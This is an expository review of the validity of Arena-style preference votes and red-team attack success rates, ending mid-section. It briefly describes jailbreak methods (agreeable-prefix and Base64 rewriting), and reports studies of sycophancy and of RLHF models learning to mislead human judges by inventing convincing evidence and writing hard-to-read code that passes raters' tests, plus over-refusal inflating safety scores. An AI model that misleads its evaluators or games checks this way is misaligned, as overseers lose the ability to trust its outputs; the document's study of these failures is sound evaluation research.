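# How well human preference ratings and red teaming measure the quality of AI systems

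## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to be valid?

Evaluating a language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) means running it on chosen inputs and drawing a conclusion from the outputs. Some conclusions are easy to check, such as whether the model adds numbers correctly, because a sum has one right answer. Many conclusions that matter to developers, buyers and governments, such as "model A is more helpful than model B" or "model A is safer than model B", can't be checked against an answer key. People often judge helpfulness by preference ratings, in which someone reads two or more answers and picks the best, or gives a single answer a score. They often judge safety by red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults.

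Each method produces a number that people treat as support for the claim. Validity is the degree to which the number does support it. Psychologists and exam designers have argued about validity since the 1950s because they also can't directly observe what they test, such as anxiety or mathematical ability.

### How people vote and how red teams attack

The best-known source of preference ratings is Arena, a public voting website. LMSYS, a collaboration of researchers at several universities, opened it as Chatbot Arena in spring 2023. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. It had gathered more than three million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited its ranking.

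*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how the platform collects votes. A visitor types any prompt, without suggestions from the site. The platform sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models until one looks better, then presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It also filters out conversations that mention the name of a model or its maker, because the vote would no longer be blind. The platform pairs models of similar strength more often because the results of those comparisons are the least certain. The Bradley–Terry model then converts all the wins and losses into one score for each model.

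The designers asked users to compare responses rather than score them out of ten because they saw no way to get so many strangers to follow one grading scheme. By January 2024, about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes. English made up 77% of the conversations, and the average conversation had 1.3 turns.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of jailbreaking, a common kind of red teaming in which the attacker tries to get a system to comply with a request it should refuse. The team starts with a set of goals, written as harmful prompts. It alters each prompt using an attack method, such as adding an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase, or rewriting the request in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. The team then sends the altered prompt to the target system under particular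 settings, such as the developer's standing instructions and the degree of randomness in the output. A judge, which may be a person, a program that looks for certain phrases, or another language model, decides whether the response counts as a success for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of harmful goals that the judge marks as achieved.

Red teaming began as a way to find faults and gradually became a way to count them. *Application*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook that treats AI evaluation as measurement, highlights two works from 2022. Ganguli and colleagues scaled up human red teaming and showed that the mix of failures changes with the effort spent looking for them. Perez and colleagues used language models to write the attack prompts, which produced more attacks but lost some human inventiveness. A team told to "try to make it do something bad" may find a failure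 nobody had thought of, and that failure is worth knowing about however the team found it. But a failure rate can't be interpreted without knowing which kinds of attack the team covered and how hard they were.

### The same answer every time, and still the wrong one

"Helpfulness" and "safety" are constructs. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word for an attribute that the tester assumes exists and shows up in test performance. Here it means the property a test is meant to measure, whether the test-taker is a person or a program.

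Reliability, a more modest requirement than validity, is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated with other prompts, with other raters or on another occasion. Even this is hard to achieve with language models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a study of moral dilemmas in which GPT models had seemed to show human-like preferences. When other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", many of the preferences reversed. A score that depends on such labels cannot support a claim about moral judgement.

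A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose twenty raters always choose the longer answer. Model A averages 400 words, model B averages 250, and A wins 90 of 100 comparisons. A month later, twenty new raters with the same habit compare the models on a hundred new prompts, and A again wins about 90. The measurement is highly reliable, and it is a decent measurement of length, but we can't treat it as a measurement of helpfulness until somebody shows that the longer answers helped more.

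Voters can become harder to satisfy while still agreeing as often on which of two answers is better. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean of 17.1%. In fourteen pairs that met often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. They propose that voters reject both answers when the better one falls below a private threshold, which rises as people get used to better AI. Picking the better answer does not depend on that threshold. The data contain no text of prompts or answers, so their case that the questions did not get harder rests on recorded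 features such as language, length and difficulty tags. Harder questions could still explain some of the rise in "both are bad" votes, though it also appears when the same voter sees the same pair again.

Whether the drift is an error depends on what the votes are supposed to measure. The rise in "both are bad" votes reflects a real change in standards if they are supposed to measure the public's current satisfaction, but it is entirely error if they are supposed to measure the quality of a model that has not changed. Cronbach and Meehl had already argued that a theory of the construct has to specify whether scores should stay stable.

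Measurement specialists distinguish two ways a test can miss its construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct causes differences in scores, as length does in the invented example. In red teaming, a model that refuses every sensitive question, including legitimate ones, will score very well if the test counts only refusals. *Application* recommends adding harmless questions to catch this. Construct under-representation means that the test leaves out part of what it claims to cover. For example, conversations that average 1.3 turns provide little evidence of how a model performs over a long collaboration. Similarly, a red-team set of weak attacks, which nearly every model resists, does not show how the stronger models differ.

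Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate roughly how much of the variance in a test's scores is irrelevant to what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a tester defines creativity as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here 0.16, so at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity scores is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, then 36% is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which would be between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for a leaderboard score and the length of answers, but only if we first define helpfulness as independent of length. That definition is open to dispute, since an answer is sometimes more helpful because it is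 longer.

### From the test to the use of the score

When Cronbach and Meehl wrote, a familiar way to validate a test was to correlate its scores with a criterion, an outcome the tester cares about for its own sake. For example, an employer doesn't care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, but will use a block test that identifies good workers. Such criterion evidence is still the most direct support for using a score in practice.

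Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with the many tests for which no adequate criterion exists. They imagined a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students sweat from their palms when told they have failed an exam. That correlation is enough to show that the test predicts sweating, but not that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. To support the anxiety interpretation, the investigator works out what else should be true if it is right. For example, scores should correlate with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness but not with social class or career aims. Support grows as predictions that could have failed turn out to be correct, while a failed prediction means that something is wrong with the test, the theory or the experiment. Cronbach and Meehl called the web of expected relations a nomological network.

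Samuel Messick, of the American testing organisation ETS, wanted validity to cover more than whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Messick (1994), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, called the old division into content, criterion and construct validity fragmented, and incomplete because it left out the values built into what a score means and the social consequences of acting on it. He proposed a single concept covering both the interpretation and the use of scores. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, also described validity as "a matter of degree, not all or none", which later findings can raise or lower.

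A use-centred definition became the profession's official one in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American associations in education, psychology and measurement publish jointly. The current edition, from 2014, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a stated interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Cronbach and Meehl had already written in 1955 that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", and they wanted separate evidence for each type of inference. Messick and the *Standards* extended this idea to decisions.

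Whether Arena is valid depends on how its ranking is used. A company may use the ranking to choose a chat assistant for the general public, while a hospital may use it to choose a model for summarising patient records. Evidence that Arena's voters resemble the company's customers would support the company's use but provide almost no support for the hospital's.

Some theorists disagree with this definition. Lin cites Borsboom and colleagues, who argued in 2004 that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists in whatever is being tested and changes in the attribute cause changes in the score. Their condition is worth applying to AI, where it is easy to give a model a human personality questionnaire and take the result at face value. But the hospital could not rely on it to decide whether to buy, because a sound measure of general helpfulness could still be a poor guide to how well a system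 summarises records. For the decisions people make with AI scores, the definition in the *Standards* is more useful.

### Where the evidence comes from

The *Standards* list five sources of validity evidence: content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences. These sources provide different kinds of support for the same argument, and how much evidence is needed from each depends on the claim.

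Evidence from content concerns whether the questions represent the domain. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some prompts labeled "harmful" in red-team collections are harmless, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers this request helpfully counts as having failed.

Response processes concern how answers, or the verdicts on them, are produced. Lin gives the example of a model that answers multiple-choice questions based on an option's position in the list rather than its content. The same concern applies to human voters. Someone who runs the code in both answers can cast the same vote as someone who glances at the formatting, and the log that Chen and colleagues analysed doesn't show the difference. Researchers have to observe voters or run experiments with them to learn what they attend to.

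Internal structure concerns whether the parts of a test relate to each other in a way that supports the interpretation of its scores. Suppose a "safety score" averages a model's resistance to requests for weapons advice, attempts to extract private data and provocations towards hate speech. If models that do well on one do no better than average on the others, the average is hard to interpret, and two models with equal scores may have quite different weaknesses. High agreement among the parts can also be misleading. Lin warns that training a model to be agreeable can make it endorse every socially desirable item on a questionnaire, which inflates the apparent consistency.

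Evidence from relations to other variables includes criterion evidence and simple agreement with other measures of the same thing. Chiang and colleagues report that Arena's crowd votes agree well with expert raters' votes. This counts against the possibility that the crowd votes at random, but it is not criterion evidence, because the experts were also choosing between answers and may share the crowd's tastes. Criterion evidence for helpfulness might show that users of the higher-ranked model finish their work with fewer mistakes. Cronbach and Meehl caution against treating any one check as final. Teachers' judgements were the original standard for Binet's intelligence scale, but psychologists later came to trust the scale over the teachers when the two disagreed.

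Consequences are the most contested of the five because a bad outcome does not by itself show that a score is wrong. It bears on validity when it is caused by a fault in what the score measures. If developers train models to score well on a red-team test that rewards every refusal, the models may stop answering ordinary medical questions. That harm to users comes from the irrelevant variance in the score, so it is evidence against interpreting the score as a measure of safety.

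### Four levels between an idea and a number

The five sources help with a test that already exists. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, focus on how a test is created, and adapt a framework with four levels that the political scientists Adcock and Collier published in 2001. The top level, the background concept, is the loose collection of all the things people mean by a word. The second, the systematized concept, is an explicit definition that ties the word to things one can observe. The third is the measurement instruments, or the procedures and materials, and the fourth is the measurements, or scores. The table applies the levels to the two claims; the definitions in its second row are illustrations.

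| Level | "More helpful" | "Safer" |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by a helpful answer: correct, clear, suited to the person, good for them later on | Everything people mean by a safe system |
| Systematized concept | For example: the person completes the task correctly and with less effort | For example: the system does not breach a written policy, over a stated range of requests and attackers |
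| Instrument | The website, its four buttons, the pairing rule and the ranking formula | The prompt set, the attack method, the system settings and the judge |
| Score | The model's rating | The attack success rate |

Wallach and colleagues use the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Their hypothetical team picks the groups, settles on a definition and searches the research literature for linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as likening a group to an animal or a disease. The number of times each pattern occurs is an indicator, and the sum of the indicators is the amount of demeaning text. The team completes all these steps, which define what it will measure, before it recruits annotators, writes their guidelines and counts the patterns.

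Separating the definition from the procedure makes it clear which one a mistake belongs to. If disabled people object that the list omits the habit of calling them "inspirational", the definition is at fault, and better annotators would not fix it. If a bug drops one pattern from the sum, only the procedure needs fixing. Chouldechova and colleagues give an extreme example for red teaming, in which undesirable behaviour is defined as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". A program could apply this definition without error, but the resulting rate would have nothing to do with safety.

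Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Two well-known tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, gave crowdworkers only a general definition, so the workers had to decide whether a factually true generalisation about a group is a stereotype. Arena deliberately takes the same approach, leaving each voter to decide what "better" means.

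That choice is reasonable. The person who asked the question knows what they wanted, and open-ended questions often have no correct answer to check against. Live prompts also avoid a problem with fixed question sets, which can leak into training data. These reasons support using the ranking to show which answers Arena's visitors prefer on the prompts they bring, because the votes record that preference almost directly. Anyone who makes the larger claim that a higher-ranked model is "more helpful" has to supply the definition that the site left out and then show that the votes fit it.

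Wallach and colleagues support their proposed framework with worked examples, but they do not test whether teams that follow it build better evaluations. They also note that the framework traditionally leaves out the population from which the data come. Social scientists often start with a fixed body of data, whereas someone evaluating an AI system has to decide which users, requests and attackers the score should represent. Arena's population is whoever visits and whatever they type. A red team's population is whatever its prompt set happens to represent, and Chouldechova and colleagues find that many studies report a rate without saying what that population is.

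## What do people reward when they choose between two answers?

A vote doesn't record why someone preferred an answer, so researchers infer what people reward in two ways. They can run an experiment that changes one property of the answers, such as how confident they sound, and see whether the ratings change. Or they can use regression on existing votes to estimate how strongly each property is associated with winning. The experiment gives better evidence about causes, because a property associated with winning may not be the reason an answer won. The regression covers many more votes, from people who brought their own questions.

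### Which errors cost an answer points

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, used both methods. They began with ten kinds of error that would count against an answer to almost any request: harmful content, bad grammar, stepping outside a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions about format, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresenting material in the request (which they call inconsistency) and self-contradiction. Four language models of the time wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Human-written reference texts brought the total to 900. One group of crowdworkers marked whether each text contained each error. A separate group, who never saw the list, scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked.

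The researchers then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten had some effect. Refusal lowered the score most, and factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less, so a wrong answer scored better than no answer, other things being equal. The four errors with no measurable effect were the rarest, at under 1% of texts, so the data can't show whether people mind them.

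Raters may not care much about factual errors, or they may not notice them, and either could explain why errors have so little effect on their choices. The second explanation looks at least partly right. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, crowdworkers agreed at 0.94 on whether a text was a refusal but only at 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Refusals are easier to spot than errors such as a false date, which take work to find. This also weakens the regression somewhat, because it relied on the crowdworkers' own marks to identify which texts contained errors. When such marks are unreliable, the estimated effect of an error usually comes out too small.

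Raters also had trouble judging each fault separately. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters gave it the lower score more than 97% of the time, but they also marked it as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither property depends on the prompt. A bad first impression seems to affect raters' other judgments. Overall scores also followed the errors more closely when raters went through the list of errors first, so a preference rating depends partly on what the rater has just been asked to look for.

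### Confident answers hide their mistakes

For their experiment, the same team gave models hidden instructions about tone. They told the models either to sound cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Two other instructions were to use simple language and to use complex language. The models produced 1,500 new texts, and a separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone as intended.

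Changing a model's tone might also change how many mistakes it makes, so the researchers checked about 300 texts themselves and used their counts to estimate the true error rate. The table compares these counts with the crowd's.

| Instruction on tone | Factual errors, crowd | Factual errors, researchers | Inconsistency, crowd | Inconsistency, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
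| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

From the cautious to the assertive texts, the rate of factual errors reported by the researchers nearly doubled, while the rate reported by the crowdworkers fell by more than two thirds. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers in the cautious texts but less than a tenth as many in the assertive texts, even though their instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Complex language did not have this effect on the number of factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

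The researchers' counts are the weakest part of this evidence. They knew what they were testing, and with 300 texts across five styles, each style had only about 60, so a single text changes a rate by nearly two percentage points. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the gap between the crowd and the researchers is too large for a handful of texts to explain.

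It is less clear whether confidence also raises the overall score. Ratings of assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but good answers may just sound more assertive. In the experiment, assertive texts scored slightly higher than texts written with no instruction, and cautious texts scored lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters punish refusals most. Refusals don't explain the result on unnoticed errors, which holds when they are left out.

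### Length, layout and citations

Raters in this experiment also preferred longer answers, until the text began to repeat itself. Length affects votes in nearly every analysis, including more recent ones. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks on models that search the web and cite pages. Longer answers won more often, but length had less than half as much effect when the user wanted to look up a single fact (a coefficient of 0.156, compared with 0.334 over all prompts).

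Answers with more citations also won more often. To find out whether voters cared what the citations contained, the team took about 800 conversations and used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning about as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

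The most likely explanation is that most voters see a link and don't open it. But Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis is correlational. A thorough answer may contain many citations of both kinds and win because it is thorough. The language model that sorted the citations will also have made mistakes. An experiment that swapped good links for irrelevant ones without changing the text would be a much better test.

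### How style control works

The coefficients for length and citations come from a technique called style control. The Bradley–Terry model explains each vote by the strengths of the two models alone. Style control adds the differences between the two answers to the same formula and estimates everything together:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + b₁ × (difference in length) + b₂ × (difference in formatting)

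The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance of winning and the chance of losing, so zero means an even match. The numbers b₁ and b₂ are the same for every pair of models and measure how far votes shift with length and formatting. The remaining strengths are the style-controlled scores. They predict which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting.

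In an invented example, model A beats model B in 640 of 1,000 votes, or 64%. In 200 of those votes, the two answers were similar in length and layout, and A won 106, or 53%. In the other 800, A's answer was longer and had more list items, and A won 534, or 67%. So most of A's lead comes from votes in which it also had the advantage in style.

The regression makes the same comparison, but it uses the size of each difference and covers all pairs of models at once. Suppose that in a typical vote among those 800, A writes 400 words and B writes 200, while A uses 12 list items and B uses 4. Dividing each difference by the total gives 0.33 for length and 0.5 for formatting. If the votes on the whole site yield coefficients of b₁ = 1.2 for length and b₂ = 0.36 for formatting, length adds 0.40 to A's log-odds and formatting adds 0.18. A's win rate of 67% in these votes corresponds to log-odds of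 0.70. That leaves 0.12 for the difference in strength, which corresponds to a win rate of 53%.

The calculation assumes that votes involving long answers are otherwise like votes involving short ones, which may not be true. If A gives long answers mainly on subjects it answers more accurately, the regression attributes to length some of the preference that is due to accuracy.

### Is clear layout part of quality?

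A developer whose model drops in a style-controlled ranking can fairly object that adjusting for layout removes part of the helpfulness the ranking is meant to measure. People find a well-organised answer easier to use, so layout is part of what makes it helpful.

The evidence partly supports the developer. Length matters much less when the question asks for a single fact than when it asks for an analysis, which would be unlikely if voters simply counted words. Raters also stopped rewarding length once an answer repeated itself. Some of the apparent preference for long answers is probably a preference for answers that cover the question.

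Links that support a claim make an answer better, but a citation count includes irrelevant links too. A ranking that controlled for this count would therefore take credit away from well-sourced answers as well as padded ones. Controlling for word count has the same problem, since a useful example can be as long as a pointless preamble.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the site began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into comparisons. In these votes, people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term to its ranking formula to correct for each effect. Correcting for position loses nothing of value, because being on the left doesn't make an answer more helpful. Length is harder to classify, and its effect varies with the kind of question. In August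 2025 Arena returned its search leaderboard to the ordinary formula by default, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat.

Whether to control for layout therefore depends on how the score will be used. A company choosing a chat assistant for the public should probably leave the effect of layout in the score, because its customers will read the answers on a screen. If a model's output goes straight into another program, headings are useless and may do harm. An experiment could settle part of the question for human readers by giving two groups the same content in different layouts and measuring which group finds the information faster and with fewer mistakes. Without such evidence, publishing scores both with and without the control is sensible. If A leads B in both, the dispute about layout doesn't affect their order. If A leads only without the control, anyone who calls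 A more helpful has to argue that its length and layout help.

The controlled score can still reflect style, because the formula removes only the features that somebody has listed and counted. Two 300-word answers with the same headings can differ greatly in how confident they sound and how readily they agree with the user.

### Do voters prefer answers that agree with them?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because of this fault. One explanation is that people prefer agreeable answers and developers train models on those preferences.

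In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied crowdworkers' choices between 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's stated beliefs. They then fitted a regression to predict the worker's choice from these comparisons. It was right 71.3% of the time on pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large model built for the purpose.

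Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of winning, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. The workers also favored truthful answers, but when two answers were equally truthful, they were more likely to choose the one that agreed with the user.

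The weakness of this analysis is that users are often right, and a good answer will then usually match their beliefs. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, therefore separated claims by whether the user was right. It used a language model to grade answers on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. The model's judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched human judgments about 92% of the time. The study applied this grader to the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used, to Arena votes and to Community Alignment, a set of comparisons by people in five countries that was designed to capture differences in values.

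The table gives the percentage of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

| User's claim | Anthropic crowdworkers | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual, correct | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, wrong | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

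Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate. That fits the results for the Anthropic crowdworkers and Community Alignment, but it seems to understate the preference among Arena's voters. The largest gap in the table is among Arena's voters when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Arena's overall gap also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points when little depended on the claim to 16.3 when a lot did. The gap among the Anthropic crowdworkers shrank as the stakes rose, from 12.5 points to 2.9.

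There are reasons to be cautious about the 23.4. The researchers reported any category with more than a hundred comparisons, so this one may rest on few votes. Arena also usually pairs two different models, so the more agreeable one may have won for some other reason. On a simpler yes-or-no measure of inappropriate agreement, Arena's preferred answers were only slightly worse than the rejected ones.

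The datasets may differ because people find it easier to prefer a correction when somebody else is being corrected. Arena voters wrote their own prompts, so the claim they were judging was often their own. Anthropic's crowdworkers were playing the part of a user, and Community Alignment's annotators worked on a project about values. This explanation is a guess, because the three datasets also differ in their prompts and models. A study could test it by showing the same pairs of answers to the person who asked and to a stranger.

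Agreement also comes in milder forms. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but did not differ on two other measures, including one about the user's framing of the problem. So people who asked for advice seem to have liked a gentler manner. Whether that is a fault depends on the case, since sympathy may well make a hard truth easier to accept.

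### When the rater can't check the answer

Voters can judge some answers well. Someone who asked for a funny birthday poem knows whether it is funny. Voters could check other answers with some work, for example by running a program or looking up a quotation. They can't check some answers at all in the time available, often because they asked about something they didn't know. The harder an answer is to check, the more the vote has to depend on how it sounds.

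Sharma and colleagues tested whether people prefer a true answer to a persuasive false one, using 266 common misconceptions. For each misconception, a model wrote one paragraph correcting it and another defending it. To make the false paragraphs more persuasive, the team generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that an automated model of human preferences scored highest. Five crowdworkers, who were not allowed to look anything up, then compared each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions.

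This experiment tests whether people can tell a good argument for something true from a good argument for something false, and on hard questions they often can't. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which developers use in place of human raters during training, had similar trouble and preferred the false paragraph 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The experiment is often treated as evidence of sycophancy in raters, but the workers were not the people who held the false beliefs, so nobody was flattering them.

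If raters reward answers that sound right, training on their ratings could teach a model to sound right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model so that its outputs score well with a program that imitates human raters. The team chose tasks with known answers so they could measure separately how often a model was right and how often people thought it was.

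In the first task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The team trained one version on ratings of similar arguments and another on Arena votes. In the second task, a model wrote programs. There were too few human ratings of programs to train on, so the team rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people mostly test programs with a few simple inputs. The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes for each question and programmers had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements.

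| | Questions, trained on similar ratings | Questions, trained on Arena votes | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Human judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models barely became more accurate. After the models were trained on similar ratings, readers choosing between two options were wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

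People still made an effort when judging the trained models' outputs. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the outputs had changed. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, so people had to rely on their own tests, and its faulty programs often passed all of them.

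Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the output was actually correct. These models did become more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled people far less often. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than training in general.

The models were small even for 2024, with about seven billion parameters, and the raters had only three minutes for passages averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too little time to read them properly. People with an hour would surely have caught more errors. But voters on a public website get no bonus for being right, and many of them probably spend less than three minutes. The programming result is more worrying, because those raters could run the code and did. A vote reflects only the checks the voter made, even if the answer could have been checked more thoroughly.

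## Do raters agree, and can their votes make one ranking?

A leaderboard combines the votes of thousands of people who asked different questions and may want different things from an answer. One ranking can summarise their votes well if they mostly agree about which answers are better. Otherwise, the order of the models depends partly on who voted and how the formula combines the votes.

### How often two raters pick the same answer

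*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) measured how often raters agreed under fairly good conditions. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers to the 80 questions in MT-bench, each of which has a follow-up. When two raters both picked a winner on the same opening question, they agreed 81% of the time. With ties included as a third option, they agreed 63% of the time.

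These figures look better than they are, because two people who vote at random agree half the time when there are two options and a third of the time when there are three. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means the raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The 81% becomes (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.62, and the 63% becomes about 0.45.

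Chance agreement is higher when one model wins most of the time. Two raters who each choose model A in 90% of comparisons will agree 82% of the time by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). This matters for the evidence that Arena's crowd votes match expert votes. Chiang and colleagues asked two graduate students to rejudge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The study also reports how often each rater chose GPT-4-Turbo, and the corrected values in the table use those rates to estimate chance agreement. The corrected values are approximate because the calculation treats every vote as picking a winner.

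| Raters compared | Against Llama-2-13B | Corrected | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd and first expert | 72.8% | −0.07 | 73.8% | 0.20 |
| Crowd and second expert | 77.8% | 0.18 | 83.1% | 0.42 |
| The two experts | 89.8% | 0.51 | 79.4% | 0.16 |

Someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time would have agreed with the first expert in 89.4% of the battles against Llama-2-13B, far more often than the real voters did. So most of the raw agreement comes from everybody finding GPT-4-Turbo stronger overall. That is enough to rank GPT-4-Turbo above Llama-2-13B, but it is weak support for trusting a single vote or the order of two nearly equal models, which are the ones people argue about.

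### Mistakes and differences in taste

Two raters may disagree because they want different things or because one of them made a mistake. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between their experts to prompts with no correct answer, and most of the crowd's extra disagreement to voters who missed factual errors.

More votes help with random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but not with real differences in preference. If 60% of people want a detailed answer and 40% want a short one, a million more votes will only confirm that split, and the winning answer will still be the wrong choice for the 40%.

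Careful raters can disagree widely on open-ended questions. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, recruited four computer science students who cared about the work and gave them unlimited time. The students judged answers to questions such as how to improve the education system, using criteria that included organisation, reasoning and writing style. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the criteria and pairs of models. The sample is small, but carelessness is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

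The MT-bench study gives a rough idea of how firmly people hold their verdicts. When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgement. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of those willing to change had probably missed something, though others may just have found GPT-4's explanation persuasive. The gap suggests that raters often accepted the opposite verdict as reasonable but still kept their own.

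A better test would show people the same pair of answers again a few weeks later. People who reverse their own votes have made a mistake or have no firm preference, while people who repeat their votes but disagree with each other probably differ in taste. A platform that collects one vote per conversation can't make this comparison. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for careless users by comparing the model ranking implied by each person's votes with the ranking implied by everyone else's. This would catch people who click at random, but it could also flag someone with unusual tastes.

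### From wins to scores

The Bradley–Terry model starts by giving each language model a positive number, its strength. It assumes that A's chance of beating B is A's share of their combined strength:

chance that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

The odds of A winning are therefore the ratio of the two strengths. If A wins 64 of 100 decided votes against B, the odds are 64 to 36, so A's strength is 1.78 times B's. Arena's scale uses a logarithm to turn this ratio into a difference in points:

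A's lead over B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins / B's wins)

The logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25, so A leads by 100 points. The table runs the calculation in the other direction.

| Lead in points | Expected share of decided votes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 53% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Only the differences between scores have meaning. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena's method sets the general level by giving one older model a fixed score of 1,114 and counts a tie as half a win for each side. Counting ties this way pulls scores together. If A and B had 50 ties on top of their 64–36 record, A's lead would fall from 100 points to about 66.

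With more than two models, the votes usually don't fit the formula exactly. Suppose A beats B 64–36, B beats C 60–40, and A beats C 60–40. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 73–27, not 60–40. The computer then chooses scores that make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. In this example, A scores 66 points above B, and B scores 38 points above C. With these scores, A's expected wins are 59 against B and 65 against C, which add up to its actual total of 124, although A actually won 64 and 60.

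### When majority preference runs in a circle

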